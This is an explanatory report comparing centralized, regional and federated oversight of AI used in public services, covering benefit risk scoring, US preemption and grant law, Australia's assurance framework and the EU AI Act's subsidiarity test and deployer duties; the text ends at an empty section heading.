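# Centralized versus federated oversight of AI in public services

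## What does it mean to oversee public-sector AI centrally, regionally or jointly?

Many governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help run public services. Schools use it to grade work and advise pupils, benefits agencies use it to pick out claims for checking, and courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Oversight means keeping these systems lawful, accurate and fair. It covers writing rules for them, approving and auditing them, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and giving redress to people they harm.

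Most countries have more than one level of government, so they must decide which level oversees AI in public services. "The centre" here means the higher level and "regions" the lower ones. In a federation, these are the national government and its states or provinces; in the European Union, they are the Union and its member states. The same question arises in the United Kingdom between national ministries and local councils. A central body can pool scarce experts, but its rules may suit some regions badly. Regional bodies know their own services, though careless oversight in one region can harm people elsewhere. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades in fields such as parks, schools and pollution control, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

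### One risk score, several regions

Suppose a company builds a model that scores every benefit claim by how closely it resembles past claims that proved wrong or fraudulent. Several regions buy it. The benefits agency in each region sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators, who may ask for more documents, visit the claimant's home or hold back a payment. The company is the provider, the body that builds and supplies an AI system. Each agency is a deployer, a public body that uses the system.

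British councils have bought risk scores in this way. In April 2012 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national ministry for benefits, made "risk-based verification" available to all local authorities. The scheme uses a risk rating to determine how much evidence a claimant must supply. The UK government's *Local Authority Insight Survey* covered 209 authorities late that year and found that 30 were using the scheme, 24 of them with tools from outside suppliers. Use later grew, peaking at one council in three according to *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. In the United States, Thomson Reuters has offered its Fraud Detect system to agencies in at least 42 states, according to the privacy group EPIC.

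Rules for such a score determine which data it may use, how many claims it may flag and what staff must do before they stop a payment. The body that buys the tool may not set these rules. Big Brother Watch found that more than 50 councils used fraud scores for which the DWP had set targets of 25% of claims at medium risk and 20% at high risk. The wording of the rules also determines which tools they cover. In October 2026 the DWP told a member of parliament that it uses no AI or machine-learning model "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Big Brother Watch describes machine-learning models that flag Universal Credit claims to an officer, who then decides what happens. Both accounts can be true. A rule that covered only direct referral would therefore miss any score that an officer reads before deciding.

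Approval is the decision, before first use, that a particular agency may use a particular version. An audit is a closer examination by people who do not run the system. They test it on sample claims, compare how often it wrongly flags different groups, and read the code if they can get it, though often they can't. EPIC found that under most contracts Thomson Reuters kept control of Fraud Detect's source code, data and maintenance. One of the few dissatisfied councils in the 2012 survey complained that it did not know what profile the company used to identify risk. An auditor with no better access than that council could not explain why the tool flagged anyone.

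Monitoring tracks a system's results after approval. The DWP runs its own algorithm to score housing benefit claims, and in a pilot 68% of the high-risk claims involved an overpayment. Big Brother Watch reports that in actual use, only 34% of full reviews led to any change in payment. Since "any change" is broader than "overpayment", these figures if anything understate the fall. Someone had to collect outcomes from the councils after the pilot to detect it.

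Once a fault comes to light, incident handling involves suspending the tool, warning other deployers, getting the provider to repair it and tracing the people affected. Redress means giving those people an explanation, an appeal, a corrected decision or back payment. It depends on an official who has the case file and the power to change the outcome. Under risk-based verification, council officers could raise a risk score in some circumstances but could not lower one that looked wrong.

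### The level that runs a system, the level that pays and the level that checks

A single level of government rarely handles every part of a benefit. In British housing benefit, the DWP scores more than two million claims a year and passes about 400,000 of the riskiest to councils. The councils must review these claims, with very little discretion over whom to skip, and central government pays for the work. The councils also write to claimants, read their documents and suspend the benefit if no reply comes.

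The American food aid programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), is organised differently. States run it, and the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. The US Department of Agriculture publishes each state's error rate, which *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) describes as the percentage of benefits paid above or below what people should have received. From October 2027, that rate will also affect state budgets. Most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags problem cases. Because the error rate measures only payments, a state could do well on it with a tool that no federal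 official has examined. A financial adviser also warned Blake that a state could lower its spending by demanding so much proof that eligible people give up.

Responsibility is even harder to place where a few companies build the systems. Twenty-five states have contracts with the consulting firm Deloitte for the systems that decide who is eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Those states had 53 million enrollees in April 2023, and the federal government pays most of the systems' cost, according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*. State officials and Deloitte staff together turn policy choices into code, and lawyers and consumer advocates told KFF Health News that it can be difficult to know who is at fault when something breaks. A Deloitte executive responded that the technology belongs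 to the states. This evidence covers eligibility systems in general, and many of their errors have nothing to do with AI, but a state that buys a risk score enters the same kind of contract.

### Three arrangements and the floor

Under centralized oversight, a national authority sets the rules and checks compliance. For a model that scores claims for investigation, the authority would decide what data the model may use, test it, and hold every agency to the same terms. Under regional oversight, each region sets its own rules and checks compliance, so the model's provider may face different tests in every region that buys it. Federated oversight divides these tasks between the national authority and the regions under common rules, and the regions keep real powers. For instance, a national laboratory might test the model, while each region decides how many claims its investigators should open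 and hears the appeals.

Von Hagen (2002) argues in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* that federalism is more than decentralized administration and requires that governments at each level be able to decide matters in their own field according to their own preferences. A regional office that only applies national instructions is therefore a branch of the centre and does not have "real powers".

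A floor is a central minimum standard that regions may exceed but not undercut. For the risk score, a floor might require a person to read the file before any payment stops. A cautious region could add a second reader, but no region could drop the first. The Canada Health Act is an example from outside AI. Health care in Canada is mainly a provincial power, and Breton points out in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure* that the Act sets minimum standards for some aspects of provincial programmes and leaves the others free to vary. Constitutions differ on which level has the legal power to set floors or to forbid regions from exceeding them, and the European Union has its own test, subsidiarity, for when the Union may act.

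### Oates's decentralization theorem

The economist Wallace Oates made the classic argument for regional choice in 1972 and returned to it in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999). It concerns public goods, meaning services that everyone in a jurisdiction consumes at the same level. If central provision saves no money and no region's choice affects people in another, welfare is at least as high when each region gets the level that is efficient for its own residents as when all regions get any uniform level. It is normally higher if the regions' needs differ.

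If two regions want different levels, a uniform level cannot suit both, and if they want the same level, regional choice produces it anyway. Oates's *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002) includes regulatory powers as well as spending among the functions that governments have to allocate, and oversight of AI is one such power.

The most important condition is the absence of spillovers, which are costs or benefits that one region's choice brings to people in another. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) gives the example of residents who use the parks of the next town. The risk score has several spillovers. If national taxpayers fund the benefit, they pay for one region's wrong payments wherever they live. A provider that can sell an untested version in one region has less reason to repair the model that its other customers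 use. TransUnion, one of the British suppliers, keeps a national register of claimants to cross-reference risk checks from different councils, so a poor check in one town may affect how another treats the same person. Spillovers can also be good, as when one region's audit uncovers a fault and the provider fixes it for everybody.

### A worked illustration

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the two forces pull against each other. Let strictness of oversight run from 0 to 10. Region A has many claimants with irregular earnings, whom the score often flags wrongly, and its ideal strictness is 8. Region B has few such claimants and a small staff, and its ideal is 4. Each region loses the squared distance between its standard and its ideal. It also loses *c* for every point by which the other region's standard falls below 10, so *c* measures the strength of spillovers.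 With standards *a* and *b*, the losses are:

- Region A: (*a* − 8)² + *c*(10 − *b*)
- Region B: (*b* − 4)² + *c*(10 − *a*)

When each region sets its own standard, it chooses its ideal one, because its choice doesn't affect the harm that reaches it from outside. A then suffers 6*c* from B's laxity and B suffers 2*c* from A's, for a total of 8*c*.

If the centre imposes one standard on both, the total loss is smallest at a standard of 6 + *c*/2, which is halfway between the two ideals plus a correction for spillovers. The loss is then 8 + 8*c* − *c*²/2. This is less than 8*c* only when *c*²/2 is greater than 8, so *c* must exceed 4. When *c* is below 4, the poor fit causes more loss than the spillovers.

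The regions could also keep separate standards but take into account the harm they do to each other. Each would then set its standard *c*/2 above its ideal. For *c* up to 4, the point at which A reaches the top of the scale, the total is 8*c* − *c*²/2, which is always 8 less than under the uniform standard. The results for *c* = 2 are as follows.

| Arrangement | Standard in A | Standard in B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Total loss |
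|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each region follows its own ideal | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| One uniform standard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Central floor of 5 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Separate standards that count spillovers | 9 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 14 |

Region A does best under uniformity, even though it is the worst arrangement overall. A strict region may therefore campaign for a national standard that makes the country as a whole worse off.

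A floor of 5 achieves half of the possible saving, but a floor of 6 brings the total back to 16, and a floor of 7 raises it to 19. Von Hagen concludes more generally that a centre that sets a minimum should set it below the level it would choose as the only provider, which here means 5 instead of 7.

The centre can use matching grants to achieve what the floor cannot. Under the grants Agrawal and colleagues describe, the centre pays part of the cost of a regional service at a rate that reflects the spillover. If the centre here paid 2 for each point of strictness, A would choose 9 and B would choose 5 on their own. But the centre may lack reliable information, because von Hagen warns that regions can misstate their costs and needs. He cites a study of American federal grants that found only a very weak link between the grants and actual spillovers.

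### What the theorem takes for granted

Oates compared regional choice with a centre that can only impose uniformity. An all-knowing centre could order 9 in A and 5 in B, but he thought this unlikely because a central agency does not know what each place needs, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some areas more than others. Breton finds the assumption of uniformity unconvincing and observes that Canada's federal government pursues different fisheries policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Both points apply to AI. A national regulator could set different limits for different regions, but to set them well it would need the regions' own records of which flags turned out to be wrong.

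The theorem also leaves out savings from doing things once, which may be large for software. In the illustration with *c* = 2, central oversight would have to save more than 6 points to do better than separate standards. But A and B can share a test without sharing a standard. One laboratory can measure how often the score wrongly flags people, and A and B can each decide what error rate they will accept.

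Stronger spillovers always help the central option in the illustration, but not in every model. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that the central option's advantage can shrink as spillovers grow, if regions left to themselves would spend more on the service than the centre would. The comparison is also static, and it leaves out what regions learn from each other's trials, the temptation to let a neighbour pay for a trial, and regions that loosen standards to attract business.

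For benefit claimants, the most important assumption is that regional governments serve their residents. Claimants are usually a minority, and a region may choose a lax standard because it is cheap. Suppose a strictness of 7 would be best for B's residents, including claimants, but B's government still picks 4. With *c* = 2, the total loss from separate standards rises from the 16 shown in the table to 25, while the loss from a uniform standard of 7 falls from 22 to 13. The central government may also fail to serve residents. Von Hagen advises giving regional choice more weight where citizens have little control over the central government and local preferences differ widely.

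## Who may set the rules in the United States and Australia?

A national government may know the best floor for a benefit score but lack the legal power to impose it. In both the United States and Australia, the states run most schools, police forces and courts under their own constitutions, and the national constitution limits what the national government can make them do. Both national governments have written detailed rules for AI in their own agencies but have so far left the states to write rules for theirs.

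### Preemption, commandeering and grants

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can therefore preempt state rules, either expressly or by passing a law that a state rule contradicts. Courts sometimes also infer that federal regulation of a field is so complete that states cannot add their own rules. If Congress gave companies a right to sell risk scores without revealing how they trained the models behind them, a state law requiring every seller to reveal its training methods would have no effect.

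A federal law can preempt state law only if it applies to private parties, though. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court had applied the same rule, known as the rule against commandeering, in *Printz v. United States* (1997) to a law that made local sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. By the same reasoning, Congress could not make a state's benefits staff audit a risk score, or make the state legislature require such audits.

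State agencies must still obey federal laws that apply to them as users of a technology. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on the sale of drivers' records by state motor vehicle departments because the limits applied to the states as owners of databases and also covered private resellers. A federal law that set a maximum error rate for anyone who uses a risk score, whether a bank or a benefits agency, would probably be upheld for the same reason. Congress could therefore set minimum standards for the states' own AI. It could not require state officials to enforce those standards, so it would have to send federal inspectors or persuade the states to help.

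Congress usually persuades states with money. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) allowed it to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear, relate to the grant's purpose and leave the state a real choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that states had no real choice because those that refused to expand Medicaid could lose all their existing Medicaid money, on average more than a tenth of a state's budget. A milder condition, such as requiring an independent test of any eligibility software that federal money helps to buy, would be much easier to defend. Congress already attaches conditions to food aid. But grant conditions bind only the states that take the money, and the executive branch can add them only where Congress has authorized it to do so.

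### The exemption for a state's own use

Recent federal proposals to displace state AI laws have mostly concerned laws that regulate companies. The earliest and broadest, a clause in the 2025 budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The clause, as quoted in Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), did not distinguish between companies' systems and public agencies' systems, so it could have covered a state law on the state's own welfare algorithms. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

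Hung argues that the clause strained the Constitution because it would have displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. This is doubtful for laws that regulate companies. Congress has long barred states from regulating air fares, and the Court in *Murphy* accepted that ban because it gives airlines a right to set their own prices. The argument is stronger for laws that regulate public agencies, because when a state restricts only its own agencies, it is hard to find a private party whose freedom Congress would be protecting.

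On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. This one set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and directed White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft could not propose preempting lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI".

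The White House published the advisers' proposals on 20 March 2026. The *National Policy Framework* (2026) proposes that Congress leave certain matters to the states, including "Requirements governing a state's own use of AI", whether in procurement or in "services they provide like law enforcement and public education". It does not name welfare or courts, but the word "like" shows that law enforcement and public education are only examples, and a benefits office plainly provides a state service.

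The Policing Project, a group that works on the law of policing, concluded in *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* that state laws on police AI are "entirely permissible" under the federal policy. That is right about the legislation the White House wants, but the exemption in the order covers only that legislation. The order's sections on lawsuits and grants contain no similar exemption. Federal agencies must consider whether they can make discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce an AI law that conflicts with the order. As worded, this could include a law on the state's own agencies. The White House criticised Colorado's law for banning unequal effects on protected groups, and some states apply the same test to AI in their own offices.

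A lawsuit against such a law would be unlikely to succeed. The order lists interference with interstate commerce among the possible grounds for suing, but the Supreme Court does not apply the limit on such interference when a state is choosing what to buy for itself. The Court also requires unmistakable wording before it reads a federal law as interfering between a state and its local bodies. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Court allowed Missouri to bar its towns from offering telephone service, even though a federal statute protected the right of "any entity" to offer it.

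The exemption covers a state's own purchase and use of AI, so it is less helpful to a state that wants to regulate providers in general. The White House would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models. A benefits agency could still refuse to sign a contract unless the provider handed over its test results. But a state law requiring every developer to publish such results would be at risk, even if public agencies were the main readers. A large state can get the information through its contracts, but a small school district may have to accept whatever terms the company offers.

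### Where the bills in Congress stand

In June 2026 two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and the preemption would expire three years after enactment. The draft expressly exempts laws of general applicability and laws on AI use or deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. A state rule requiring a caseworker to read the file before a payment stops governs use, so the draft would not preempt it.

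The line is less clear for rules that apply before a system goes into service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws impose duties on both developers and deployers, and that a law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release could count as regulating development. The draft would also have removed some information that public buyers can use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data among the laws the draft would displace. In the same article, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

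The sponsors narrowed the proposal within weeks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced a successor, H.R. 9925, on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a scale that only the largest AI developers reach and far beyond any ordinary model for scoring benefit cases. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "State procurement and use rules" among the laws that the bill preserves, so an exemption that readers had to infer from the June draft is now explicit.

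On 19 November, Trahan proposed a further change that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes as "floor preemption". Under this proposal, somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the bill, which is difficult when one state requires more audits and another requires faster incident reports.

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Senate negotiators have a draft bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace some state laws by implication, but EPIC argues that the commission lacks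 the power to do this. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

### Rules for federal agencies

The federal government has been much more specific about its own use of AI. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued memoranda governing how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22).

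M-25-21 requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the results, train the system's operators, ensure that a person can intervene, and give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and the agency reports the waiver to OMB.

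M-25-22 addresses the kind of supplier control that EPIC found in state contracts for fraud scores. Federal contracts must protect the agency against dependence on a single supplier and let it keep testing what it has bought. A supplier may not train commercial models on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires contract terms on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models.

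The memoranda do not bind states, because they are instructions within the federal executive branch and rest on statutes about federal agencies. The Social Security Administration must follow them when its staff use AI to decide a claim, but a state Medicaid agency does not have to, even if federal money pays for most of its eligibility system. To extend the rules to that agency, Congress would have to write them into the terms of the Medicaid grant or pass a law covering all users of such systems. States can still copy the memoranda, and a provider that has prepared test results for a federal customer can give the same results to a state at little extra cost.

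### Three state approaches

Connecticut passed one of the earliest general laws on AI in state government, Public Act 23-16, in 2023. New York followed in 2024 with the LOADinG Act, short for Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government. In 2025, Texas passed House Bill 149, which covers both companies and public bodies, and Senate Bill 1964, which covers state agencies and local governments.

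| | Connecticut (2023) | New York (as passed in 2024) | Texas (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A central department publishes a list every year | Agencies disclose existing systems to the legislature | Agencies list their systems in technology reviews |
| Impact assessment | Before use, with later checks by the central department | Before use and at least every two years | For systems that control important decisions |
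| Human review | No general duty | Continuing review for benefits and for decisions that affect rights | No general duty |
| Enforcement | An agency may not start using a system it has not assessed | An agency must stop using a system that it finds to be biased | The attorney general enforces House Bill 149, and individuals cannot sue under it |

New York's version was the most demanding as originally written, but the governor signed it in December 2024 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amending law of February 2025 focused on a statewide inventory and on disclosure of the tools that agencies use in employment decisions. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of a strict state law than as a guide to what New York's agencies must do now.

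These laws offer limited protection to a claimant whom a risk score has wrongly flagged. An inventory lets a journalist or lawyer discover that the score exists, and an assessment may stop an agency from buying a bad one. But agencies mostly do the assessments themselves, and these laws give claimants in Connecticut and Texas no right to have a person read their file. Connecticut comes closest to an outside check because its Department of Administrative Services examines systems that other agencies run. Even there, the head of the agency planning to use a system decides beforehand whether it would discriminate unlawfully.

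Texas has also centralized authority over AI rules at the state level. House Bill 149 overrides city and county rules on the use of AI, so Houston cannot add a stricter one.

### Australia's agreement among governments

Australia's national government has legal powers much like those of the American one, but it has more freedom to attach conditions to grants. Under section 109 of the constitution, a valid federal law prevails over an inconsistent state law. Section 96 lets the federal parliament make grants to the states on whatever terms it thinks fit, and the High Court has never limited financial pressure on the states as the US Supreme Court did in *NFIB v. Sebelius*. Federal school funding already comes with conditions, and parliament could add one about AI. The High Court does, however, protect the states' ability to function as governments. In *Melbourne Corporation v Commonwealth*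 (1947), it struck down a federal law that would have controlled which banks the states and their local councils could use.

Australian ministers chose to negotiate over AI in government, and in June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*. Assurance here means checking, with evidence, that a system does what it should and that the agency has dealt with the system's risks.

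The method came from New South Wales, the most populous state, which had required its agencies to use an AI assurance framework since March 2022. Project teams there answer questions about possible harm, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and rate the risk of each. Projects with high remaining risks can go to a review committee that includes outside experts. Ministers based the national framework on this one, combining it with the eight AI ethics principles that the federal government had published in 2019.

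The national text is more general than the one it was modelled on. It sets out five foundations: governance of AI, governance of data, attention to risk, use of technical standards, and procurement. It also lists practices for agencies under each ethics principle. An agency that wanted to buy a benefit score would name the people responsible for it, check whether the data suited the purpose, assess the risks across the life of the system, and require access to test results in the contract. It would also tell claimants that it uses the score and give them a way to challenge the outcome.

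The framework has no legal force. It contains no penalties and creates no regulator, and each government writes its own policies to carry it out. It also does not require one state to accept another's assessment. The governments therefore share principles and vocabulary, but each checks its own agencies.

The Australian federal government's policy on its use of AI took effect in September 2024. It required most federal agencies to name an accountable official within 90 days and publish a statement on their use of AI within six months. A second version, in force since 15 December 2025, phases in internal registers of AI uses and impact assessments for the more significant ones. Like the OMB memoranda, the policy applies only to federal bodies, but in Australia these include the agency that pays most welfare benefits. American states run their own food aid and Medicaid offices, so the OMB memoranda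 leave out far more of the welfare system.

Australian states have continued to develop separate tools. New South Wales revised its framework and renamed it the AI Assessment Framework, which its agencies must use. Queensland issued a governance policy in 2024, along with a questionnaire called the Foundational AI Risk Assessment. A company that sells the same tutoring system to schools in Sydney and Brisbane may therefore have to supply evidence for two assessments based on the same eight principles.

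## How does the European Union divide oversight between itself and its members?

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that sells the same tutoring system to schools in Lyon and Leipzig faces one set of rules. The Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies directly in all 27 member states, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. The Union routinely orders its members to carry out its laws, whereas the US Congress may not order state officials to carry out federal law. But the Union may legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and where it shares a power with its members, it must also pass the test of subsidiarity.

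### The test in Article 5(3)

Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act outside its exclusive powers "only if and in so far as" its members cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action" (quoted in European Parliament, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity*, 2025).

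The test does not apply to exclusive powers, such as customs duties. Rules for the single market are a shared power, so the AI Act had to pass it. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts EU laws and must first show that the members' own efforts fall short, whether national, regional or local. It must then show that the Union would do better. Because of the words "in so far as", one part of a law can pass while another fails. For example, an EU rule on how companies test a benefit score might pass, while an EU rule on how many claims each agency may flag might fail.

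"Scale" and "effects" in Article 5(3) correspond roughly to the savings from doing things once and the spillovers in Oates's argument. Oates also counted the loss when a uniform rule suits some places badly, which Article 5(3) leaves out. That loss is considered, if at all, under proportionality, the separate requirement that EU action go no further than its objective needs. A bigger weakness is that the Union chooses the objective. If the objective is a single European market for AI, no member can achieve it alone, so the comparison favors Union action by definition.

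### Eight weeks and eighteen votes

National parliaments can object to a proposal before it becomes law. Under the early warning procedure, which began in 2009, each chamber has eight weeks from receiving a draft to send a "reasoned opinion", a formal statement that the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two. A third of the votes, 18 of 54, triggers a "yellow card", according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). For drafts on freedom, security and justice, a field that includes policing, 14 votes are enough.

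A yellow card requires the Commission to reconsider its proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. If more than half of the votes go against a proposal, an "orange card" allows the Union's lawmakers to reject it on grounds of subsidiarity alone. Regional parliaments mostly have to persuade their national parliament to object. Germany's 16 states, the Länder, have a more direct route because their governments sit in the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, which casts one of Germany's two votes.

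The European Parliament noted in November 2025 that national parliaments had produced three yellow cards since 2009 and no orange one. The first, in 2012, concerned a proposal on strikes and other collective action in cross-border business. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of political support, but maintained that it respected subsidiarity. The second concerned a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept its proposal, and 20 member states eventually set up the office without the others. The third concerned workers whom employers send to another member state. Parliaments in 11 member states had objected, but the card had no effect.

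The procedure has led to only two cases before the EU's Court of Justice, and the judges found no breach in either. In 2024, the French National Assembly became the first parliamentary chamber to bring such a case, over an asylum law. That case was still open when the Commission reported in September 2025.

Parliaments seldom come near the threshold. The European Commission received 14 reasoned opinions in 2024, six of them from Sweden, and the most contested proposal drew six of the 18 votes needed. Eight weeks gives a parliament little time to read a long draft, form a view and find allies abroad. The European Parliament wants to extend the period to twelve weeks. A conference of national parliaments has asked for ten weeks and a threshold of one quarter, but the Commission opposes a lower threshold and believes it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow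 card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

### How the AI Act passed the test

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it argued that no member state could regulate AI effectively alone because AI systems cross borders inside products and services. It also argued that diverging national laws would fragment the market, leave companies unsure of their duties and protect people unevenly. The proposal's main legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to make the single market work.

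Article 114 does not let the EU harmonise national laws merely because they differ. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive on tobacco advertising for this reason and because parts of the ban did nothing to help trade. The AI Act is less open to such a challenge, since companies sell the same grading tools and risk scores in several countries.

The Commission's argument is weaker for public deployers. A benefits agency in Lisbon sells nothing across a border, and if it uses a poor risk score, the people it harms are mostly in Portugal. The best reason for EU law to cover the agency is that a provider can repair a fault only if its customers keep records and report problems, so duties on the provider work badly without some duties on the deployer. That justifies an EU rule on keeping logs more easily than one on how an agency should assess the effects of its own decisions.

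No parliament made this a formal objection. The European Parliament's *COM(2021)0206*, which records national parliaments' submissions on the proposal, lists seven chambers: both Czech chambers, the Portuguese Parliament, the German Bundesrat, the Polish and French senates and the Italian Chamber of Deputies. It classes all seven submissions as contributions, which carry no votes. These include the Portuguese Parliament's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2021), despite its title. The Italian and French texts arrived in 2022 and 2023, far too late to count. All 16 reasoned opinions the Commission received in 2021 concerned other proposals, on subjects such as climate, health and migration.

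Defenders of the system can reply that members have better ways to protect themselves. Their ministers sit in the Council, which must approve most EU laws with the European Parliament. A law like the AI Act needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. National parliaments can hold their ministers to account, and the European Parliament notes that some members let their parliaments do so while a law is still under negotiation. American state governments have no comparable seat in Congress. EU governments used their Council seats to have national security excluded from the AI Act, and all 27 backed the final text in February 2024.

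This reply is convincing for national governments but much less so for everyone below them. Cities and most regions have no vote in the Council, where national governments negotiate rules for their own ministries and police. The duty on public bodies to assess the effects of high-risk AI on people's rights came from the European Parliament and was not in the Council's version of the Act.

### From the provider to the claimant

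The Act bans a few practices outright, including software that infers pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the other rules that matter for public services apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by use in its Annex III:

- **Education:** systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in tests.
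- **Benefits:** systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- **Justice:** systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A separate entry covers tools with which the police assess the risk of reoffending.

A model that scores benefit claims for investigation is a borderline case for this list. A provider could argue that it only decides which files an officer reads first, and that the officer evaluates eligibility. The same distinction between referring a claim and informing an officer caused confusion over the British fraud models. Even for a listed use, a provider may declare a system low-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, as a model that scores individual claimants would.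 The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasons and register the system.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human control, and test accuracy and security. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements. In education, benefits and justice, the provider does this check itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and enters the system in an EU database. No public authority has to approve the system before a school or benefits agency buys it.

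The deployer's duties come next. A public body must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. It must also register its use. Before the first use, it writes a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has to describe:

- how and how often it will use the system, and for how long;
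- which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer;
- who will supervise the system, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The body sends the result to a national authority, which does not have to approve it. The amending regulation lets the body refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating passages from it. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to provide a template. An agency that builds its own risk score is both provider and deployer, so it has the duties of both.

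Each member must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems after they reach the market. It can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). If an authority restricts a system and nobody objects within three months, the other members must take corresponding measures. But each member decides how far its authority may fine public bodies, so a company could pay a heavy fine for a faulty risk score while the agency that misused it pays nothing.

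The market surveillance authority for AI used in courts must be the data protection authority or a body with similar independence, and it may not interfere with judges as they decide cases. An equality body that suspects discrimination can get a system's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. The 2026 amendments let deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but do not require anyone to look for bias.

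A claimant who loses a benefit can complain to the market surveillance authority and require the agency to explain the role a high-risk system played in the decision. The Act does not restore the benefit, so the claimant has to appeal under national law to get it back.

### How much stricter can a member be?

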